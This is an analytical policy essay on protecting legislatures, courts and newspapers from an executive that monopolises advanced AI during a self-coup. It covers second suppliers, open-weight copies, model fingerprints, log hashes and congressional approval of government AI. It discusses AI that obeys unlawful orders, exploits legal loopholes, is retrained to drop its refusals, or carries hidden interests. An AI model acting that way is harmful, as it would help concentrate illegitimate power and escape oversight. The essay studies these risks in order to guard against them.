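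The defenders might have gained more from AI if they could get the records. They could have used it to compare government advertising with news coverage, or to look for patterns in provisional judges' decisions. A model five months behind his would have been good enough, since they had years to do this work. But it could not have given them access to the intelligence service's secret budget, and somebody would still have had to publish the results.

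Losing AI altogether would have been much worse than having an older model. Suppose an executive issues 100 rules and contracts a month and a committee can examine 20 of them. With AI, the executive can issue 500. If AI also makes the committee five times as productive, it can examine 100, which is still one in five. Without AI, the committee can examine only one in 25. Ministers still have to approve what AI drafts, which limits the increase, but a small oversight body could fall behind quickly if only the executive had AI.

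Davidson emphasises that such struggles go back and forth. In Venezuela, opponents jailed the head of state for a time, but he returned to power and the country eventually became authoritarian. An incumbent who responds to each setback slightly faster or more cleverly than his opponents may benefit much more over ten years than in one night. This is the best argument for caring how good each side's AI is compared with the other's.

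A loyal AI workforce would have changed Montesinos's methods less than Yoon's. He could have automated surveillance and much of the censors' work, which would have left fewer people able to expose him. But he paid television owners for their audiences and judges for their legal authority, and using AI to write news bulletins and judgments would not have given him either. To replace the judges with AI, the government would have had to change the law openly, which would have given its opponents something to resist.

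Montesinos's reliance on people also helped bring him down, since the tape that Channel N broadcast showed him paying a legislator. If software had done more of the work, there might have been fewer bribes to film. Investigators could have looked for the software's logs instead, but the intelligence service would have controlled them.

### Two questions to keep apart

An analyst needs to ask both whether the defenders have better AI and whether the president still needs human soldiers, because the answers can differ in the same country. The defenders could have better AI and still face a president who no longer needs soldiers. A president who does need them could still issue new decrees for years, faster than parliament can keep up.

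| | The incumbent still needs many people to cooperate | Machines under his control can do most of their work |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders' AI is as good as his** | In a fast attempt, soldiers and officials usually decide the result. In a slow one, defenders can keep up if they also have records and legal powers. | He could win a fast attempt despite their equal AI. In a slow one, they may prove that he is breaking the law but find nobody to enforce a ruling. |
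| **Defenders' AI is much worse** | A fast attempt changes little, except through hacking or better planning. In a slow one, he can act faster than they can investigate and respond. | He has the advantage in both, and defenders may not understand what he is doing until it is too late. |

The incumbent's need for cooperation matters more in a fast attempt, because officers, police and officials have to act within hours. The Seoul example suggests that their hesitation can matter more than several months of progress in AI. During slow aggrandizement, the quality of the defenders' AI matters more, as long as judges, broadcasters and officials are still human. Data, tools and uninterrupted access are likely to matter more than the model's exact age.

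The conclusion about fast attempts is fairly secure for countries where people still operate the army and police, although it rests on a small number of failed self-coups. The main exception is a large lead in hacking. The conclusion about slow attempts is less certain, because nobody has observed a long political struggle in which only one side had good AI. The predictions about loyal AI workforces are the least certain, because they depend on machines that governments are not known to have and on whether those machines would obey an unlawful order.

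Even before robot armies exist, analysts can examine how much the incumbent needs people. They can list the jobs whose holders could delay or refuse an unlawful order, including clearing flights, granting access to election records, approving payments and controlling the doors to parliament. For each job, they should find out whether a person still makes the decision, whether software advises that person, and who can change the software's rules.

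## Sixth step: choose protections the executive cannot switch off

A parliament that worries about losing its AI might sign up with a second supplier. But if a ministry holds both contracts, one official can end them in the same afternoon. An analyst should put four questions to any proposed protection:

- Who can revoke it?
- How fast can they do that?
- On whose computers does it run?
- Which part of the gap does it close: the model's age, its safeguards, the compute, or the data and tools?

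How quickly the executive can dismantle a protection matters as much as whether it has the legal power to do so. A protection that takes three months to dismantle will outlast a fast self-coup but do little against slow aggrandizement.

### Keeping the accounts open

In the earlier numerical scenario, keeping their commercial accounts cut the defenders' lag behind the president from five months to one. To keep such accounts, legislatures and courts need contracts in their own names and money that no ministry can freeze. A parliament whose budget passes through the finance ministry could pay its suppliers a year in advance and require them to promise 90 days' notice before ending the service.

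Neither measure helps if the government gives an order directly to the supplier. In June 2026, every customer lost access to Fable 5 within hours, regardless of who had signed the contract. A second supplier protects against most of this risk, provided its model runs on a different cloud company's computers. The State Department's chatbot kept working after the ban on Claude because it already ran on several models. A legislature can do the same cheaply because it needs only a few dozen emergency accounts, but staff need to use them occasionally so they remember how to log in.

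### A right to the same models on the same day

A law could require any developer that supplies a model to the executive to offer it to the legislature and the highest courts on the same day and the same terms. Forethought similarly proposes that if developers do not release AI with powerful strategic abilities to the public, trusted people outside the executive should get the same access as the head of state, such as legislators from several parties, auditors, journalists and officials from friendly governments. If even they cannot have a capability, they should at least be able to monitor how others use it.

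The duty should fall on the developer, so that a court or parliament never has to ask the executive for permission. The executive could still call its use "testing" or classify the model, so a good law would define testing narrowly and require the developer to tell the legislature when officials first get access.

At present such a right would remove a head start of about a month. With the length of tasks that models can handle doubling every four months, that head start lets the president's model handle tasks about 1.2 times as long. The right is therefore less urgent than keeping the accounts open. It would matter far more if developers began to reserve their best models for governments for a year, because the president's model could then handle tasks eight times as long.

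Officials will object that a dangerous model could leak from any institution given early access. Forethought accepts that sharing can give dangerous capabilities to terrorists or foreign adversaries, but considers the risk of a coup highest when only one actor has access. It would not share military capabilities widely, and would give cyber tools first to people who secure critical systems. Those people should include the technicians who protect a parliament's network.

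The risk also depends on what kind of access defenders receive. A legislator's aide who uses the model through an account on the developer's computers cannot copy its parameters, and the developer can log what the aide asks. Those logs must not go to the executive, or the president could read the legislature's plans.

### A copy that nobody can recall

An open-weight model on the institution's own hardware is the only AI on this list that neither a supplier nor a ministry can switch off remotely. The model would be four to six months behind the best one on sale, perhaps more, and the defenders would have little compute, but it would be good enough for drafting a motion or searching case law.

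Suppose a parliament pays $400,000 for a server with enough memory for a strong open-weight model and keeps it for four years. The hardware costs $100,000 a year, and the technicians who run it probably cost more. Most national parliaments can afford this, but a county election office can't and would do better to share a machine with others.

Soldiers can still carry a server away. In Lima in 1992, soldiers kept legislators out of the building that held the legislators' papers, so a second copy of the system should be kept somewhere else, such as a university or a regional court. Both copies need the constitution, the statutes, the rules of procedure and members' contact details, because a model without these documents may generate false versions of them. Someone also has to install a newer model every few months.

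Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which gives a president an easy reason to ban them from government buildings. The concern has some basis. Forethought warns that a developer could train a model to serve somebody's hidden interests and that testers might not notice. A model running on a machine with no internet connection couldn't send anything out, but it could still give bad advice. A cautious parliament would keep models from two countries and compare their answers.

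### Technicians who work for the legislature

Legislators also need people who can tell them whether the executive's AI is better than theirs. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with security-cleared staff and secure computers for examining classified systems. O'Keefe argues that Congress should not depend on executive bodies such as CAISI for this information.

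The executive investigates applicants for clearances, so it could leave the new office half empty by working slowly. Congress could reduce this risk by setting deadlines in law and by giving the office plenty of work on public models, which requires no clearance. Congress could also defund the office, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had set up to study new technologies.

Critics may expect legislators to use better AI mainly against each other, and O'Keefe's design allows for some of this. The office would have separate majority and minority staff, as congressional committees do, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have protected resources. This is more realistic than forbidding anything partisan, since a statement condemning a president's unlawful decree will look partisan to his supporters. House rules could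 still forbid using official accounts to campaign.

### States, newspapers and parties

Defenders outside the national government are harder to cut off all at once because they buy AI separately. In the United States, state courts and election offices can choose their own suppliers, though some order through the federal GSA's catalogue. A president can still pressure them. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order concerns regulation rather than purchasing, but a state that required AI developers to give its courts equal access might have to defend that law in court.

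*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this. Publishing the list of partners would make such favoritism much harder.

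Newspapers and civic groups need AI that does not depend on government money. Channel N in Peru had this kind of independence because it relied on a solvent newspaper rather than state advertising. Universities could let these groups use an open-weight model on university machines during an emergency, but this works only where the government controls neither the university's budget nor its chips.

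### AI that refuses unlawful orders

None of these measures would have helped in the version of the Seoul scenario where obedient machines replaced hesitant officers. Guarding against that danger requires limits on the executive's own AI.

O'Keefe and his co-authors had earlier proposed *law-following AI*: a government system should refuse to break the law even when the official in charge orders it to, as a conscientious civil servant would. O'Keefe points out that AI lacks a human official's ordinary reasons for refusing, such as fear of prison or concern about their reputation after leaving office.

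He also admits that the law will always have gaps, and a clever AI will be good at finding them. Using a loophole is legal, so a system that only follows the law will not refuse to do it. This problem is worse in a self-coup, when people disagree about what the law is. Fujimori had a decree ready that suspended the parts of the constitution that obstructed him, and an AI that treated the newest decree as binding would have enforced it.

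Somebody has to settle such disputes, and Forethought finds a danger in each way of doing it:

- The AI could follow what the author of its rules intended. The author would then have too much power, since nobody else can check an unstated intention.
- It could follow the predicted judgment of a committee, such as a court. If powerful AI obeyed the committee without question, the committee could seize power itself.
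- It could make its own reasonable reading of the text. An unexpected loophole might then lead it badly astray.

Forethought recommends testing systems on a very large number of difficult cases before deployment. Past self-coups are a good source of these cases. A tester could give the system Fujimori's decree, or Yoon's proclamation with the names changed, and see whether it helps carry it out.

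Law-following AI also runs on the executive's computers, so officials who hold the parameters could retrain the model to obey them, perhaps within days. Defenders need a way to detect this. Forethought suggests that after training a model, developers take a *digital fingerprint*, a short code computed from the model's parameters, and store it in several safe places. If an auditor working for the legislature had the fingerprint and could inspect the machine, she could tell whether anyone had changed the model.

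### Permission from the legislature

O'Keefe's more recent proposal is that Congress should approve the executive's riskiest uses of AI before they start. It would work in stages:

1. Congress lists Protected Use Cases, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the deployment of troops at home, and prohibits AI in them by default.
2. It exempts development, testing and narrow systems that are unlikely to replace many officials.
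3. The executive builds a prototype and sends Congress a description with test results, safeguards, permitted users and permitted changes.
4. Congress negotiates, then votes on an ordinary bill that allows that one system. The bill can include an end date and can void the approval if officials break the conditions.

Officials who wilfully used an unapproved system, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A president could promise to pardon the crimes, but a large company might still refuse to take the risk.

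One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI, so it would block useful systems. O'Keefe concedes this but replies that an automated executive without closer oversight would be disastrous. He adds that early Congresses decided even soldiers' daily rations. Gridlock would also help restrain the president under this law, because he would have to wait for Congress, while most laws leave him free to act when the legislature is divided.

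The scheme is weakest when the president's party controls the legislature. Peru's Congress reinterpreted the constitution so that Fujimori could run for a third term, so it would presumably have approved any software he wanted as well. Giving each approval an end date helps a little, because a later legislature could let it lapse without passing a law.

Forethought would also limit command of military AI so that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of machines should pass through several officers or need approval from several senior people. More speculatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to respond to a domestic insurrection. This rule would preserve, more directly than anything else on the list, the hesitation that saved South Korea's National Assembly.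 Its weakness is that the incumbent commands the people who would have to apply it.

### Logs that the executive does not keep

Forethought also wants developers and governments to keep records of how officials use powerful AI and share them with several independent bodies. In most countries the executive would hold such records, and a president who had just won a self-coup could easily delete them.

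A legislature could hold proof of what an agency's log contained without reading any secrets. Each night, the agency's computers would send the legislature's auditors a code computed from that day's log, in the same way as a model's fingerprint. The auditors could not recover the prompts from the code, but if an official later changed or removed a line, the log would no longer match the code. To protect against the loss of the whole log, a court could keep an encrypted copy, with the key split between two institutions.

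Logging requests would not catch an official who used an unlogged machine, and it would not stop a coup on the night it happened. It would mainly affect people deciding whether to help, since they would know that prosecutors might one day read their requests. Forethought goes further and suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. A false alarm could be embarrassing or worse, so the alert should go to people who can check it quietly.

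### When a developer's refusals do not apply

Developers already write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution, for example, forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Forethought wants every developer to have rules against its models helping with coups and to write those rules into government contracts.

These rules may not constrain a government with special terms. The developer may train a separate version of the model for it. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The contract may also let the government's lawyers decide what is lawful. On classified machines, the developer cannot see the requests or stop officials from training the model not to refuse.

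A model that refuses harmful requests can still fail to recognize a self-coup. Forethought notes that some preparation looks like legal activity, such as lobbying, and that misuse may become visible only across many sessions. A model that sees only a single request for a list of officers due for promotion has no reason to refuse it.

A legislature could require suppliers to report when they give the executive a version of an AI system with fewer safeguards. Defenders would then know which customers a developer's public promises do not cover, although reporting would not restore the safeguards.

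Hegseth objected that no company should have a veto over an elected government. He had a point, because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that refuses an unlawful order today might refuse a lawful one tomorrow for commercial reasons. The best reply is for the legislature to write the most important limits into law. Under O'Keefe's scheme, a supplier that refused to supply an unapproved surveillance system would be obeying a statute. If the government also has several suppliers, no single company's refusal can stop its lawful work.

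Three Democratic senators have proposed such limits, according to MeriTalk. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance and from carrying out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require a designated human commander to keep the final say over any use of force by autonomous weapons.

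Schiff's rule would preserve less of the check than it seems to, because one loyal commander could approve everything. A colonel, several lawyers and a police chief slowed Yoon because each could hesitate independently.

### Limits on the power to restrict a model

Governments need some power to take a dangerous model off the market, and few people would dispute that after the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a clear temporary power to restrict a model. It wants disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to override the decision, whichever law the government uses.

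The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, contains a detailed version of such a power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first on a preliminary determination that expires after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

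If the danger is imminent enough, the secretary can act without notice and explain afterwards, which largely answers the worry that legal safeguards would slow the response to a dangerous model.

The bill would give defenders much more information than the letter that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it would not necessarily have kept the models running. A provisional order can last 45 days, which is longer than the 18-day shutdown and far longer than any legislature has to stop a fast self-coup. Congress could fix this by requiring every order to leave an older model from the same developer available. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, but no law required it.

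The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still give another reason, such as foreign spies or an unreliable supplier. The procedure probably would not cover the supply-chain-risk designation against Anthropic, a label more typical for companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The think tank's condition that the safeguards apply whatever authority officials use is therefore worth having.

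In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot override an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. A safer design than an override would have the restriction lapse after a few weeks unless Congress votes to continue it. The FRONTIER Act's orders expire, but the commerce secretary can renew them without asking Congress.

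The bill also omits illegal seizures of power from its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers mass casualties, a billion dollars in damage and loss of control over a model. The definition excludes lawful federal activity as well. Developers could therefore comply fully without testing whether their models would help a president close the legislature.

### What Congress could pass, and what it can do alone

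At the start of December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these bills, and those that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire.

| Bill | What it could do for defenders | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Put time limits and court review on some orders against models | In two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Guardrails Act and the two other Senate bills | Limit military AI and surveillance | Introduced |
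| Defence authorization bill for 2027 (H.R. 8800 and S. 4784) | Change how the Pentagon buys AI and what suppliers may do with its data | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate while staff negotiate |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan outlined a new version on 19 November and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but would not affect their procurement rules. The new version would allow stricter state laws to remain in force. Her office had not released its full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

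The defence bill is the most likely of these to become law soon, because Congress normally passes one every year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House approved its version 216 to 212 in July, and the Senate voted 50 to 46 that month on opening debate, short of the 60 votes needed. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. She lists, among other provisions, a House limit on special contract clauses for commercial products and a rule against training commercial models on government data. The first might help a supplier resist unusual terms, but neither would give Congress or a court access to anything. In November legislators were mainly trying to add controls on chip sales to China.

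The election will help less than one might expect. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. They need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on a Senate bill. If the president vetoes a bill that limits his own powers, they need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

Each chamber of Congress can change its own rules, approve more AI suppliers and allow AI agents without the president's signature. The Senate's ban on agents is self-imposed. A new House caucus on AI, with more than two dozen members, plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. It could also respond to the sudden loss of a model.

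Congress can also refuse to fund the computers. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The request is part of a $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by simple majority. The House's budget resolution makes room for only $60 billion of that package, so computers would compete with drones and missile defence for that money. Legislators who approve the funding could require access for their own auditors to the logs and the machines.

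### An audit of the United States

This table applies the four questions to the United States at the start of December 2026. "An order to the supplier" means a measure like the June export directive.

| Protection | Who can revoke it | How fast | Whose computers | What it closes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's own AI accounts | Each chamber, or the executive through an order to the supplier | Hours, by such an order | The suppliers' | Most of the gap in model age | In place, with several suppliers |
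| Federal courts' accounts | Each court, or the executive through an order to the supplier | Hours for one supplier; no single order ends them all | Mostly the suppliers' | Model age | Uneven |
| Right to the executive's models | Congress, by repealing the law | Months | The suppliers' | Model age and safeguards | No such law |
| Open-weight copy | The institution, or troops who seize it | Hours, by force only | The institution's | Part of the gap in model age | A Louisiana court is testing servers; none announced in Congress |
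| Cleared AI experts for Congress | The executive, through clearances; Congress, through funding | Days to months | Congress's | Knowledge of the gap | Proposed |
| Congress's approval of high-risk AI | Congress by law; a president who ignores the law | Months lawfully, at once unlawfully | The executive's | None, but it keeps the president dependent on people | Proposed |
| Logs outside the executive | Whoever controls the logging | At once for new entries, not for old ones | Auditors' or a court's | Knowledge of how officials use AI | Proposed |
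| Developers' refusals | The developer, or officials who hold the parameters | Days | The developer's or the executive's | None; they limit what the executive can do | Weak for national security customers |
| Limits on orders against models | Congress by law; a president who picks another legal ground | Months lawfully, at once by another route | Not applicable | Keeps accounts open | Pending; Anthropic's injunction covers one dispute |
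| State courts' and election offices' AI | Each state, or the executive through an order to the supplier | Hours for one supplier | The suppliers' or the state's | Model age | In place but uneven |

The defenders can buy good models from several companies, but they have little way to learn what the executive uses. The cheapest protection is to give each chamber and the Supreme Court its own copy of an open-weight model. This requires no new law, and the institutions may already have the money.

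### An audit of a country with a stronger executive

The next example is invented, but several of its features come from real cases. A digital ministry buys AI for all three branches of government from one foreign company and runs other software in a state data centre. The government can dismiss many judges, as it could in Peru in the 1990s. The opposition has a third of the seats in parliament, and the country has an independent election board, two solvent newspapers and a public university.

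| Protection | Who can revoke it | How fast | Whose computers | What it closes | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's AI accounts | The digital ministry | Hours | The foreign supplier's | Model age | A contract in parliament's name, paid a year ahead |
| Courts' accounts | The digital ministry | Hours | The foreign supplier's | Model age | A joint contract for the courts and the election board |
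| Second supplier | Nobody yet, because none exists | Not applicable | Another company's, preferably in another country | Model age | A few dozen accounts outside the ministry's network |
| Open-weight copy | Troops, or the ministry if it sits in the state data centre | Hours | Parliament's, with a second copy abroad | Part of the gap in model age | One server, plus small models on opposition members' laptops |
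| Technical experts | The ministry, if it employs them | Days | Parliament's | Knowledge of the gap | Two or three people on parliament's payroll |
| Newspapers' AI | The government, through tax or licensing pressure | Weeks to years | The supplier's or the newspapers' | Model age | Accounts paid from subscriptions, not state advertising |
| Approval of the executive's AI | The president's majority | One vote | The executive's | None, but it keeps him dependent on people | End dates that need a two-thirds vote to extend |
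| Logs outside the executive | The ministry | At once | The state data centre | Knowledge of how officials use AI | Nightly codes sent to the newspapers and a foreign auditor |

Much of the right-hand column needs the ministry's consent or a majority in parliament, and the opposition has neither. Its members can still buy laptops and private accounts, and the newspapers can pay for their own tools. The foreign supplier can also sign separate contracts with parliament and the courts under its own country's law. A ministry official who wanted to cut them off would then have to persuade a company abroad, which may take longer than the self-coup lasts.
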